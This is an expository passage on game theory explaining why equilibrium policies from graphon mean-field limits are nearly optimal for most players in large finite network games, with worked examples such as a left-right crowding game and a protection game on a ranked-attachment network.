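# Why policies optimal in the mean-field limit are nearly optimal in large finite network games

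## Games with very many players and their limits

Mean-field game theory studies how large numbers of players make decisions over time when each player has little effect on the others but their combined behaviour affects everyone. Examples include drivers choosing routes, traders selling shares and people deciding how much to socialise during an epidemic. Because a game among thousands of such players is too large to solve directly, researchers solve an idealised game with infinitely many players and apply the solution to the finite game. They then need to prove that the solution is nearly optimal there. Mathematicians proved this years ago for identical players who all affect one another equally. For players on a network, where each responds to its own neighbours, the results are more recent and have exceptions.

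### The finite game

The finite game is a stochastic game, a type Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, in which the players' actions and chance determine what happens at each stage. It has N players and decision times t = 0, 1, …, T − 1. Each player is always in one of finitely many states (susceptible or infected, say) and chooses from finitely many actions. The players draw their initial states independently from a common distribution μ_0. At time t, a player in state x who takes action u receives the reward r(x, u, m_t) and moves to state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, u, m_t), where m_t gives the fraction of the N players in each state. The other players affect a player's rewards and transitions only through m_t, to which each of them contributes 1/N.

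A policy π is a rule that gives, for each time t and each state x of the player itself, the probability π_t(u | x) of taking action u. Such a rule makes no use of the other players' states, of m_t, or of anything the player went through earlier. If player i uses the policy πⁱ, its payoff is the expected sum of its rewards over the T stages, J_i(π¹, …, πᴺ). This depends on everybody's policy, because everybody's policy shapes m_t. Player i's gain from deviation is the most it could add to its payoff by changing only its own policy:

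gain_i = max over π of J_i(π¹, …, π, …, πᴺ) − J_i(π¹, …, πⁱ, …, πᴺ),

with π standing in the i-th place. The gain is never negative, since a player may always keep the policy it has. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if every player's gain is zero, and an epsilon-equilibrium if no player's gain exceeds ε.

Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an example that one can work out by hand. Every player starts in the middle and goes left or right, once. It then pays a cost in proportion to the number of players on its side; let the cost be the fraction of all players there, itself included. Suppose everyone goes left with probability 1/2. A player then expects half of the others on either side, pays the same on average whichever way it goes, and has nothing to gain, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead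 that everyone goes left with probability 0.6. Going right for certain now saves a player 0.12 × (N − 1)/N on average, which for 100 players is just under 0.12. These policies form an epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.12 and fail to form one for ε = 0.1. (The game has other exact equilibria. If N is even and half the players always go left while the other half always go right, nobody gains by crossing over.)

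### Why exact equilibria are out of reach

Most games are harder to solve than this one, partly because of their size. A player that could see everyone would have to plan for every joint state, and 100 players with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 10³⁰.

Computing an equilibrium can be hard even when N is small. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in the class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for one. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that even approximate Markov perfect equilibria, in which players act on the current joint state and do so well from every starting point, are PPAD-hard to compute. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford showed in *The Complexity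 of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) that the problem remains hard when at most one player can act in each state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that, for some fixed ε > 0, computing policies that are within ε of optimal from every state is PPAD-hard even with two players. For exact equilibria, the known upper bound is a different class, FIXP, according to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025).

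These are worst-case results about general stochastic games. A game in which the other players matter only through m_t has more structure, which may make a solution easier to compute but does not settle whether one exists.

A game with finitely many players, states, actions and stages always has a Nash equilibrium when all players see the joint state, but an equilibrium in own-state policies is not guaranteed. Cui and Koeppl (2021), whose network game is central to this subject, call even the existence of such equilibria "problematic" in *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria*. The difficulty is that a player does not see m_t, which is random when there are finitely many players and affects the player's rewards and movements. The player's own past is evidence about m_t, so the best reply to the others may depend on that past, which an own-state policy cannot take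 into account.

A game may have no equilibrium if a player forgets her earlier choices. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, illustrate this with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and the shot succeeds only if the two choices agree. The goalkeeper dives to one side. This game has no equilibrium. Neither player can favour a side in equilibrium, because the other would exploit it. But if both choose evenly at random, the shooter's two choices often disagree, and she can raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1 by picking the same side both times.

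Nash-style existence proofs require a player's best replies to form a convex set, so that any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Against a goalkeeper who favors neither side, shooting left both times and shooting right both times are both best replies, but mixing them separately at each decision does poorly. An equilibrium would exist if the shooter could toss one coin at the start and follow the result both times, but that requires memory. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a given game with forgetful players has an equilibrium is computationally hard. The shoot-out is not a mean-field game, so it shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist but not how often this happens in games with very many players.

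For identical players, the problem is resolved if they can observe m_t, the distribution of players' states. In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) consider a game with discounted costs in which each player observes m_t and its own state. They prove that for any number of players an exact equilibrium exists in policies that depend only on these two observations. The proof uses the fact that if all the other players follow the same policy, two joint states with the same m_t and the same state for a given player differ only in which of the others is in which state, and this doesn't affect that player's future. The player therefore faces an ordinary, fully observed control problem. The paper also gives counterexamples showing that this reduction can fail if players can't observe m_t or if the others follow different policies.

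With ten states and a thousand players, m_t can take about 3 × 10²¹ values, and a policy that depends on m_t would have to specify what to do for each one. In many applications, the players could not observe m_t anyway.

### The mean-field idea

If every player in the left–right example independently goes left with probability 1/2, the fraction of players on the left has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for 100 players and 0.005 for 10,000. As N grows, this fraction becomes nearly deterministic, although each player's choice remains random. The classical mean-field game takes the limit N → ∞ and replaces the random m_t with a deterministic sequence of distributions μ = (μ_0, μ_1, …, μ_{T−1}).

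In the mean-field limit the crowd is deterministic, so a player learns nothing by watching it. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) prove in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* that against a fixed sequence μ, the best own-state policy does as well as the best policy with a full memory of the player's past. Restricting players to own-state policies, which causes so much trouble in the finite game, therefore does not worsen a player's best result in the limit.

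To solve the limit one begins with a guess at μ. A single player is too small to disturb μ, so it can take the sequence as given and work backwards from the last stage. Write V_t(x) for the most it can still expect to collect from time t onwards when it is in state x, with V_T = 0. Then

V_t(x) = max over u of { r(x, u, μ_t) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, u, μ_t) V_{t+1}(x′) },

and a policy that in every state uses only actions attaining this maximum is optimal. Now let the whole population adopt such a policy π, and compute forwards where it goes:

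μ_{t+1}(x′) = Σ_x μ_t(x) Σ_u π_t(u | x) P(x′ | x, u, μ_t).

The pair (π, μ) is a mean-field equilibrium if the policy π is optimal against the distributions μ and also produces them. The number of players appears in neither equation. Saldi and colleagues remark that a mean-field game is, strictly speaking, not a game, since it consists of one player's control problem and a consistency condition.

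Cui and Koeppl show that, with finitely many states and actions, a mean-field equilibrium exists whenever r and P are continuous. Repeatedly computing best replies may not find it, however. Suppose, in the left–right example, that 60 per cent of the crowd will be on the left. The best reply is to go right, so everyone goes right. The best reply to that crowd is to go left, and the iteration keeps alternating between the two sides. The only equilibrium is an even split, where players are indifferent between the sides. Optimality therefore allows any choice, and the consistency condition requires them to randomise evenly. For problems of this kind, Cui and Koeppl replace the exact best reply with a smoothed one, which makes the iteration converge if the smoothing is strong enough.

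The idea of a continuum of players is older than the name "mean-field game". In 1973 David Schmeidler extended Nash's existence theorem to one-shot games in which no single player influences the outcome but large sets of players do. His examples included elections and drivers choosing among roads. In 1988 Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied a version played over time. The modern theory dates from work by Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines (2006) and, independently, by Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions (2007). Both groups worked in continuous time, where two differential equations, one running backwards and one forwards, replace the two recursions above. The name comes from physics, where a "mean field" represents the combined effect of many particles.

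### From the limit back to identical players

The limit policy is of little practical use unless it also works well with finitely many players. A classical theorem of Saldi and colleagues shows that it does when there are enough of them. Let (π, μ) be a mean-field equilibrium, and suppose each of N identical players uses π. Then for every ε > 0 there is a number N(ε) such that these policies form an ε-equilibrium among own-state policies whenever N ≥ N(ε). The theorem covers infinite horizons with discounting and very general state spaces, provided the costs, the transitions and π satisfy continuity conditions. The same argument works for finite horizons. For finitely many states and actions, Cui and Koeppl give a simpler proof that needs only the continuity of r and P.

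The proof first shows that when everyone uses π, the random distribution m_t converges to μ_t at each time as N grows. If one player deviates, m_t still converges to μ_t, whatever the deviation, because that player is only 1/N of the population. The deviator's payoff in the finite game therefore approaches what the same deviation would earn against μ, where no policy does better than π. Any advantage from deviating in the finite game must come from the gap between m_t and μ_t, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

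The error can be calculated exactly in a variant of the left–right example where going right costs a flat 1/2 and going left still costs the fraction of players on the left. In the limit the crowd must split evenly, because both sides then cost the same. If N players use this policy, going left costs 1/2 + 1/(2N) on average, because a player who goes left adds to the crowd there. A player who switches from randomising to always going right therefore gains 1/(4N) on average, or 0.0025 for 100 players. (In the exact symmetric equilibrium for 100 players, each goes left with probability 49/99.) The general theorem guarantees that N(ε) exists but gives no estimate of how large it is.

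The last step of the proof matters most for network games. Saldi and colleagues need to bound how much each player can gain by deviating, but they derive the bound only for player 1. It applies to every other player too, because all players have the same costs, transitions and m_t.

### What a network breaks

In real populations, people seldom interact equally with everyone else. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, mention portfolio managers, who watch particular competitors as well as the market average, and people in an epidemic, whose caution depends on their own contacts. In a network game, each player responds to the distribution of states among its own neighbours. There are therefore N random distributions, rather than one with a single limit, and some may be close to what the limit predicts while others are not.

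A network version of the flat-cost example shows how the limit policy can fail for an individual player. Here, going left costs a player the number of its neighbours who go left, divided by N. If every player is linked to every other, the limit policy is still to go left with probability 1/2, and each player's gain from deviation is again 1/(4N). Removing all of one player's links deletes N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 links, a share of 2/N. This share tends to zero as N grows, so the limit stays the same. For the isolated player, however, the expected cost is now 1/4 if it randomises and zero if it always goes left, so its gain from deviation is 1/4 for any N. Each of the other players could gain only 1/(2N).

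Closeness of the whole network to its limit therefore cannot by itself guarantee near-optimality for every player. Cui and Koeppl make the same point in general, since a finite number of players can keep arbitrary neighbourhoods while the network converges. They instead prove near-optimality for a fraction of the players, and this fraction tends to one. Amini and colleagues extend the theory to games in which a player responds to its neighbours' actions as well as their states.

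Counting a player's position in the network as part of its state restores the symmetry, because all players then obey the same rules. Cui and Koeppl do this to prove that the limit game has an equilibrium. As they point out, the classical transfer theorem still does not apply to the finite network. Players in the recast game interact through a graphon, a function that describes the network in the limit, whereas players in the finite network interact through its actual links. This difference is a new source of error that varies from player to player, so a theorem for networks has to specify for which players the limit policy is nearly optimal and how close to optimal it is.

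## The network game and its limiting game

### Networks as functions on a square

To define a limit for networks of different sizes, we first need to write them in a common form. In a network with players numbered 1 to N, let ξ_ij be 1 if players i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, with ξ_ii = 0. We divide the interval [0, 1] into N equal pieces and assign the i-th piece, which ends at i/N, to player i. The step graphon W_N is the function on the unit square whose value at (x, y) is ξ_ij when x lies in player i's piece and y in player j's. It is the adjacency matrix drawn on the unit square, with each entry filling a cell of side 1/N.

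A graphon is a symmetric measurable function W(x, y) on the unit square with values in [0, 1]. The step graphon of an unweighted finite network takes only the values 0 and 1, but a limit graphon can also take values in between. Each player i in a network of N players has the label i/N. In the limit, a player's label determines its connections, and W(x, y) is the density of links between players with labels near x and players with labels near y.

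The obvious distance between W_N and W, the average of |W_N − W| over the square, is too strict. Suppose a coin toss decides each link. The limit ought to be the constant graphon 1/2, but W_N is 0 or 1 everywhere, so the average difference is 1/2 for every N. The cut norm lets such errors cancel:

‖W_N − W‖_□ = sup over S, T ⊆ [0, 1] of | ∫_S ∫_T (W_N(x, y) − W(x, y)) dy dx |.

For two groups of players S and T, the integral is the difference between the number of links between them, divided by N², and the value expected from W. The cut norm is the largest such difference, in absolute value, over all pairs of groups. In the coin-toss network, surpluses and shortfalls of links cancel, so the cut norm tends to zero as N grows.

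It matters that the two groups, S and T, can be chosen after seeing the network. *Limits of randomly grown graph sequences* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2009) describes a network in which each newcomer picks an existing node at random and links to every node older than the one it picked. For any fixed S and T, the link counts approach those of the function |x − y|/max(x, y). But this function is not the limit, because three random nodes form a triangle with probability 1/6 in a large network of this kind and 5/36 under the function. Newcomers of nearly the same age can pick very different nodes, so their neighbourhoods differ however large the network is. If S contains the newcomers that picked from the younger half of the existing nodes and T contains everyone, the discrepancy stays near 1/16. In a game on this network, players with almost the same label would face different neighbourhoods,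 and no policy based on the label could suit them all.

For games it is convenient to use an equivalent distance, the operator norm:

‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} = sup over |g| ≤ 1 of ∫ | ∫ (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) g(β) dβ | dα.

Let g(β) be the probability that the player with label β is infected. The inner integral is then the error we make about the infected neighbours of label α when we use W in place of the actual network. The outer integral averages the size of this error over all labels, and the supremum gives the worst case over g.

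The cut norm is at most the operator norm, because we can let g be 1 on T and 0 elsewhere and integrate only over S. It is also at least a quarter of the operator norm. A function g that takes only the values 1 and −1 reaches the operator norm. If we split the labels β by the sign of this g, and the labels α by the sign of the inner integral, we get four pairs of groups, and the cut norm bounds the contribution of each pair.

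Both norms average over labels, so they can miss changes to a single player. For example, isolating one player changes either norm by at most 2/N. In *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations*, Caines and Huang (2020) considered cut-norm convergence inadequate for their continuous-time game, which has a cluster of players at each node, because it gives too little information about individual rows. They therefore assumed a form of convergence that controls rows more tightly.

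### Three graphons and the networks behind them

Cui and Koeppl use three graphons in their experiments. The simplest is the constant W(x, y) = p. It corresponds to the Erdős–Rényi network, in which each pair of players has a link with probability p, independently of all other pairs.

The uniform attachment network grows. At step n a new node arrives, and every pair of nodes without a link then receives one with probability 1/n. Count the nodes from zero and take two of them, i < j. After N steps they are still without a link with probability

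j/(j + 1) · (j + 1)/(j + 2) · … · (N − 1)/N = j/N.

They are therefore linked with probability 1 − j/N, which in terms of labels is W(x, y) = 1 − max(x, y).

In the ranked attachment network, the node that arrives at step n links to node i with probability 1 − i/n, so older nodes are more likely to receive a link. Every pair still without a link then receives one with probability 2/n. Node j fails to link to an older node i on arrival with probability i/j, and the pair then stays unlinked through step N with probability close to (j/N)². The probability that the pair has no link at step N is therefore close to ij/N². Setting x = i/N and y = j/N gives the graphon W(x, y) = 1 − xy. Borgs and colleagues prove that both growing networks converge to these limits with probability 1.

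The integral ∫ W(α, β) dβ is the share of the population linked to label α. In the Erdős–Rényi case, it is p for every label. Under uniform attachment, it is (1 − α²)/2, so the newest nodes have hardly any links. Under ranked attachment, it is 1 − α/2, so even the newest nodes are linked to half the population.

One can also draw a network from a graphon W. Each player receives a label α_i, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and players i and j are linked with probability W(α_i, α_j), independently for each pair. One then renumbers the players in order of their labels, so that player i's label is close to i/N. Lacker and Soret (2022), in *A label-state formulation of stochastic graphon games and approximate equilibria*, note that the step graphons of such networks converge to W in cut norm. If W is continuous, the evenly spaced labels i/N work just as well as random ones.

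Convergence depends on how the players are numbered. For example, suppose the players are divided into two equal camps and each player is linked only to all members of the other camp. If players 1 to N/2 form one camp, W_N is a two-by-two chessboard for every N, and so is its limit. If the odd-numbered players form one camp, W_N is a chessboard that becomes finer as N grows. It does not converge to the constant graphon 1/2, even though it looks uniformly grey from a distance. The odd-numbered players have no links among themselves, so taking them as both S and T gives a discrepancy of 1/8 for every N.

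A sequence of networks is convergent if the frequency of triangles, and of every other small pattern of links, approaches a limit as N grows. According to a theorem that Borgs and colleagues use, every convergent sequence has a graphon W and a way to number the players of each network such that ‖W_N − W‖_□ → 0. The theorem does not provide the numbering, so in practice someone may have to estimate it.

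### The finite game on a network

The players of the network game have the same kinds of states, actions and own-state policies as in the classical game. They differ in what they respond to. Let X_t^j be player j's state at time t, and let δ(x) be a unit mass at x. Player i's neighbourhood aggregate is

G_t^i = (1/N) Σ_j ξ_ij δ(X_t^j),

so that G_t^i(x) is the number of i's neighbours in state x, divided by N. This aggregate takes the place of m_t in the rewards r(x, u, G_t^i) and the transition probabilities P(x′ | x, u, G_t^i); initial states, horizon and payoffs are as before. Write J_i^N(π^1, …, π^N) for player i's payoff.

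Since the divisor is N and not the number of neighbours, the entries of G_t^i add up to the share of the population to which player i is linked. A player with many links therefore faces a higher risk of infection than one with few, even if the same fraction of their neighbours is infected. This scaling suits an epidemic better than a fashion in which people care only about what is usual among their friends.

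Lacker and Soret's model covers the fashion case too, because it allows weighted links. Give each link of player i the weight N/d_i, where d_i is its number of neighbours, and the aggregate becomes the ordinary distribution of states among them. If the weighted networks have a limit, every label has the same total weight in it. Lacker and Soret show that an equilibrium of the classical mean-field game, with one policy for everyone, is then also an equilibrium on the graphon. A network therefore changes the limiting problem mainly when some players have more contact with the population than others. (They prove this in continuous time, for games in which the network affects rewards but not movements.)

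### The limit game

The limit game has one player for every label α in [0, 1]. Write μ_t^α for the distribution of that player's state at time t. Its neighbourhood aggregate is

G_t^α = ∫ W(α, β) μ_t^β dβ,

which is deterministic. The distributions all start at μ_0^α = μ_0 and follow the forward equation

μ_{t+1}^α(x′) = Σ_x μ_t^α(x) Σ_u π_t^α(u | x) P(x′ | x, u, G_t^α).

There is one such equation for each label, and the aggregates tie them together. Once the aggregates are known, each player's control problem stands alone. The backward recursion of the classical game, known as the Bellman equation, solves it:

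V_t^α(x) = max over u of { r(x, u, G_t^α) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, u, G_t^α) V_{t+1}^α(x′) }, with V_T^α = 0.

A limit equilibrium assigns each label α a policy π^α and a distribution μ^α such that the policies produce the distributions through the forward equation and each policy is optimal against the resulting aggregates. Amini and colleagues prove the corresponding characterisation for their more general game. They add that a policy needs to pick a maximising action only in states the player reaches with positive probability.

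A continuum of players with independent random shocks is awkward to define. Lacker and Soret point out that in continuous time these shocks do not vary measurably with the player's label, which makes it hard to integrate over the players' realized outcomes. Cui and Koeppl instead integrate the distributions μ_t^β, which do vary measurably with the label. Lacker and Soret follow one typical player whose label is random.

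To return to the finite game, one gives player i the limit policy at label i/N:

π_t^i(u | x) = π_t^{i/N}(u | x).

These are the sampled policies.

Amini and colleagues require the limit policy to be optimal only for almost every label, which does not guarantee that it is optimal at the labels i/N used in the finite games. Taken over all N, these labels are the rational numbers between 0 and 1, a set of total length zero. Replacing the policy at every rational label with a bad one would therefore leave the limit equilibrium unchanged but give every player in every finite game a bad policy. To prevent this, Amini and colleagues specify which version of the policy to use when they turn to finite games. Cui and Koeppl instead require optimality at every label, and Lacker and Soret draw each player's label at random from that player's piece of the interval.

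### What the finite-game theorem assumes

Cui and Koeppl's theorem on near-optimality in the finite game has three assumptions:

- The networks converge: with the players correctly numbered, ‖W_N − W‖_□ → 0.
- The rewards r, the transition probabilities P and the graphon W are Lipschitz continuous.
- The limit policy π_t^α(u | x) is Lipschitz continuous in the label α, apart from a finite number of jumps.

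For rewards, Lipschitz continuity means |r(x, u, G) − r(x, u, G′)| ≤ L_r Σ_y |G(y) − G′(y)| for some constant L_r, and P satisfies a similar bound. This excludes abrupt effects, such as a fine that a player must pay once their infected neighbours exceed a tenth of the population. For the graphon, it means |W(x, y) − W(x′, y′)| ≤ L_W (|x − x′| + |y − y′|).

If a population consists of a few communities, with one link density inside each and another between them, W violates the Lipschitz condition at the borders between communities. Cui and Koeppl show that their results on the finite game still hold if one can cut [0, 1] into finitely many intervals so that W is Lipschitz on each of the resulting rectangles. Only their existence theorem needs W to be Lipschitz everywhere.

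The convergence assumption requires the cut norm to tend to zero, but not at any particular rate. It also allows the limit W = 0, which arises when the typical number of neighbours grows more slowly than N. Players in the limit game then do not influence one another, so sparse networks require a different theory.

### Why a limit equilibrium exists

In their existence proof, Cui and Koeppl treat the limit game as a classical mean-field game in which a player's state is the pair (x, α). The label α is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], independently of the initial x, and never changes. If the population has joint distribution μ̃_t over states and labels, a player in state (x, α) faces the aggregate ∫ W(α, β) μ̃_t(·, dβ). A single policy π̃_t(u | x, α) shared by all players contains a separate policy π_t^α(u | x) for each label.

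The new state space is infinite, but the existence theorem of Saldi and colleagues covers such spaces if rewards and transitions are continuous. Here, their continuity depends on whether the aggregate varies continuously with α and μ̃_t, which it does when the graphon W is Lipschitz. If W had a jump, moving part of the population slightly across it could change the aggregate abruptly.

Saldi and colleagues look for a fixed point among joint distributions of states and actions. They start with a guess ν = (ν_0, ν_1, …), where ν_t describes how the population is spread over state–action pairs at time t. The guess defines a collection of sequences ν′ that meet two conditions. The state distribution of ν′ at time t + 1 must be the one that ν_t leads to, and ν′ must put all its mass on actions that are optimal against the guess at every time. Any average of two such sequences also meets both conditions,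 so the collection is convex. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a sequence ν that belongs to the collection it defines. The state distributions of this ν form an equilibrium together with the policy π_t, which in the finite case is π_t(u | x) = ν_t(x, u)/ν_t(x).

In the game with labels in the state, this makes the policy optimal for almost every label. For the remaining labels, Cui and Koeppl replace the policy with an optimal one. This changes no aggregate, because those labels form a set of length zero.

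An equilibrium can exist without a Lipschitz graphon. Lacker and Soret prove existence for every non-negative integrable W in their continuous-time setting. Amini and colleagues require the row W(α, ·) to vary continuously with α in mean square, which permits some graphons with jumps, such as the one that equals 1 when x + y ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise. But they need stronger conditions on the rest of the game. Among other things, rewards must be strongly concave in the action, and the best action must depend only weakly on the aggregate.

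None of this guarantees that the equilibrium is unique. Lacker and Soret prove uniqueness when each player's optimal policy is unique and the game satisfies a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that players dislike states crowded with their neighbours. Amini and colleagues prove a similar theorem, and another for games in which players influence each other weakly enough.

### A game of protection

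One simple game has a limit equilibrium that can be found by hand. Every player starts unprotected and decides at time 0 whether to protect itself, which lowers its reward by 0.3125. Players make no decision at time 1. Protected players then lose nothing more, and an unprotected player i loses its exposure, the number of its unprotected neighbours divided by N. In the notation above, T = 2 and the exposure is G_1^i(unprotected). The rewards depend on time, which Cui and Koeppl's theory allows. The network comes from the ranked attachment graphon W(x, y) = 1 − xy, with players i and j linked with probability 1 − ij/N².

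Players with low labels have the most links and so the most to fear. Suppose, then, that exactly the players with labels below 0.5 protect themselves. By the forward equation, labels from 0.5 upwards are unprotected at time 1 with probability 1, and the others with probability 0. The exposure of label α is therefore

G_1^α(unprotected) = ∫ from 0.5 to 1 of (1 − αβ) dβ = 0.5 − 0.375α.

The expected loss from staying unprotected falls from 0.5 at label 0 to 0.125 at label 1, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.3125, the same as the cost of protection. The Bellman equation gives V_0^α(unprotected) = max{ −0.3125, −(0.5 − 0.375α) }. Protection is therefore better for labels below 0.5 and worse for labels above it, and the two choices are equally good at 0.5. The rule "protect if the label is below 0.5" is a limit equilibrium because it is optimal against the population it produces. A player that does the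 opposite loses 0.375 · |α − 0.5|, which is at most 0.1875 and very little for labels close to the threshold.

There is no other equilibrium, apart from changes at label 0.5 or on a set of labels of length zero. Let q(β) be the probability that label β stays unprotected. The exposure of label α is ∫ q(β) dβ − α ∫ β q(β) dβ, which decreases strictly in α unless almost everyone is protected. But if almost everyone were protected, exposure would be zero and nobody would pay for protection. So in any equilibrium the players protect below some threshold c and not above it. Nor can everyone go without protection, since exposure would then be at least 0.5. The threshold must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, where exposure equals the cost:

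(1 − c)(1 − (c + c²)/2) = 0.3125.

Both factors on the left are positive and fall as c rises, so c = 0.5 is the only solution.

The game meets all three assumptions. The loss is Lipschitz in the aggregate, the transitions do not depend on the aggregate, and 1 − xy is Lipschitz. The policy has a single jump, at 0.5. Cui and Koeppl found a similar pattern when they solved a longer epidemic game numerically. Players with more links took more precautions but were still infected more often. Under uniform attachment, players with labels near 1 took no precautions.

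In a finite game with 100 players, under the sampled policies, players 1 to 49 protect themselves and players 50 to 100 do not. Averaged over all possible networks, player 50 has 31.125 unprotected neighbours and an exposure of 0.31125, very close to the limit's 0.3125. The number of unprotected neighbours varies from network to network, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. If player 50 has 32 or more, it would have done better to protect itself.

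## How optimality in the limit becomes near-optimality in the finite game

### Nearly optimal for nearly everyone

Removing all of one player's links leaves the limit unchanged but can let that player gain a lot by deviating, so a guarantee for network games has to allow exceptions. A set of policies is an (ε, p)-equilibrium if at least a fraction 1 − p of the players can each gain at most ε in reward by deviating. In a (0.01, 0.05)-equilibrium among 1,000 players, at least 950 could gain no more than 0.01 each, and the other 50 could gain any amount. When p = 0, this is an ordinary ε-equilibrium.

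Cui and Koeppl cite two earlier uses of the notion, in Guilherme Carmona's *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players* (2004) and in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (2020), by Romuald Elie and co-authors. Cui and Koeppl round the required number of players down to a whole number, ⌊(1 − p)N⌋, while Amini and colleagues do not round, so the two versions differ by at most one player.

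The exceptional players might not keep to their policies, since some of them could gain a lot by switching. Cui and Koeppl argue that this does little harm to the others if the exceptional players' share p is small. In the game of protection, for example, their switching changes no other player's exposure by more than p, so it raises no other player's gain from deviation by more than p. In longer games the effect can spread from neighbour to neighbour, but for a fixed number of stages it still tends to zero as p does.

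The central result is Cui and Koeppl's Theorem 3. It applies to a limit equilibrium (π, μ) under the three assumptions listed earlier: the networks converge in cut norm; r, P and W are Lipschitz; and the policy is Lipschitz in the label apart from a finite number of jumps. Then for every ε > 0 and p > 0 there is an N′ such that the sampled policies π¹, …, πᴺ form an (ε, p)-equilibrium whenever N > N′.

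The number N′ depends on ε, p, the game and the sequence of networks, and the theorem gives no value for it. The exceptional players may change with N. The payoffs are averages over the players' random states and actions but not over networks, so the guarantee applies to the particular networks in the sequence.

### The comparison

Fix a player i. Let F_i(π̂) be its payoff in the finite game when it uses the policy π̂ and everyone else keeps the sampled policies. Let C_i(π̂) be the payoff of label i/N in the limit game when it uses π̂ against the equilibrium aggregates. Adding and subtracting two limit payoffs gives

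F_i(π̂) − F_i(πⁱ) = [F_i(π̂) − C_i(π̂)] + [C_i(π̂) − C_i(πⁱ)] + [C_i(πⁱ) − F_i(πⁱ)].

The left-hand side is what player i gains by switching from πⁱ to π̂. The middle bracket is the gain from the same switch in the limit game, which is never positive because πⁱ is optimal there. Each outer bracket compares one policy's payoffs in the two games. Suppose the two payoffs differ by at most ε/2 for every policy player i could use. Then each outer bracket is at most ε/2, so no switch gains more than ε, and gain_i ≤ ε.

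For example, player 60 of 100 in the game of protection stays unprotected. In the limit, label 0.6 has an exposure of 0.275, and protection costs 0.3125. If player 60 happens to have 32 unprotected neighbours, its exposure is 0.32. It would then gain 0.0075 by switching to protection, which is the sum of the three brackets, 0, −0.0375 and 0.045. The general argument gives an upper bound of 0.09 on this gain, twice the largest difference between the two games. The bound is larger than the actual gain because it leaves out the 0.0375 loss from switching in the limit and includes an error in the payoff from protection, which is the same in both games.

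The middle bracket is harmless only if the limit policy is optimal at the exact label i/N. Amini and colleagues' definition of equilibrium does not guarantee this, but they prove it when the graphon is continuous and the policy is Lipschitz in the label. Let R(α) be the most that the player with label α could gain by deviating in the limit game. Under these conditions, R is continuous. It is zero at almost every label so, being continuous, it is zero everywhere.

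### Why the payoffs must be close for every deviation

To show that a policy optimal in the limit is nearly optimal in the finite game, we must compare the two games' payoffs for deviations as well as for the prescribed policy. In the game of protection, player 10 protects itself and loses 0.3125 in both the finite game and the limit, whatever its links. If we delete all its links, it would lose nothing by staying unprotected in the finite game, but 0.4625 in the limit. Player 10 therefore gains 0.3125 by switching in the finite game, even though its prescribed policy still has exactly the same payoff in both games.

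Cui and Koeppl simulated only the prescribed policy. They drew random networks of up to 100 players from their three graphons and ran the game 10,000 times at each size. The largest gap between any player's average payoff and its limit payoff shrank as N grew. Measuring the gains from deviation would have required computing the best deviation for nearly every player. They consider this intractable because, in the finite game, a player's own state is not a Markov process and the joint state is too large to work with. The simulations therefore support the part of the argument about πⁱ, but only the proof supports the part about deviations.

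The payoffs must also become close at the same N for all deviations, because the best deviation may change as the network grows. If the required N′ depended on the deviation, the network might always be too small for the payoffs to be close under whichever deviation was best at that size.

With finitely many states, actions and stages, a simple argument rules this out. If we hold a player's action probabilities fixed at all times but one, its payoff is linear in the remaining ones. The difference between F_i and C_i is therefore largest at a policy that never randomises, and there are finitely many of those. Checking them all would be a poor way to estimate N′, because even Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game, with two states, two actions and 50 decision times, has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. It is better to look for error bounds that do not depend on the deviation.

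### How much one deviator changes for the others

If player i ends up in a different state, one entry of a neighbour's aggregate falls by 1/N and another rises by 1/N. The direct effect on any aggregate is therefore at most 2/N in the norm ‖G − G′‖ = Σ_y |G(y) − G′(y)|. The change also has indirect effects, because neighbours who face a different aggregate may move differently and so affect their own neighbours.

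To bound the total, imagine running the game twice, with and without the deviation, and matching the random draws as closely as possible. Let d_t be the expected number of other players whose states differ between the two runs at time t, divided by N. On average, no aggregate then differs by more than 2(d_t + 1/N). Let L_P be the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, so that

Σ_x′ |P(x′ | x, u, G) − P(x′ | x, u, G′)| ≤ L_P ‖G − G′‖.

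A player who is in the same state in both runs but faces the aggregates G and G′ moves to different states with probability at most L_P ‖G − G′‖/2. Therefore

d_{t+1} ≤ d_t + L_P (d_t + 1/N), with d_0 = 0,

which gives d_t + 1/N ≤ (1 + L_P)^t / N. The deviator changes the aggregates at time t by at most 2(1 + L_P)^t / N on average. For a fixed number of stages this is a constant divided by N, whatever the deviator does, although the constant can grow exponentially with the number of stages.

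Cui and Koeppl include the deviator in their estimate of the population error. The deviator occupies a piece of length 1/N on the interval of labels, and its action probabilities there differ from those of the limit policy by at most 2 in total. This adds a multiple of 2/N to the error. In the game of Amini and colleagues, neighbours also respond to a player's action, so a deviator can affect them before its state changes. This effect is also of order 1/N because the actions are bounded.

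### The deviating player's own path

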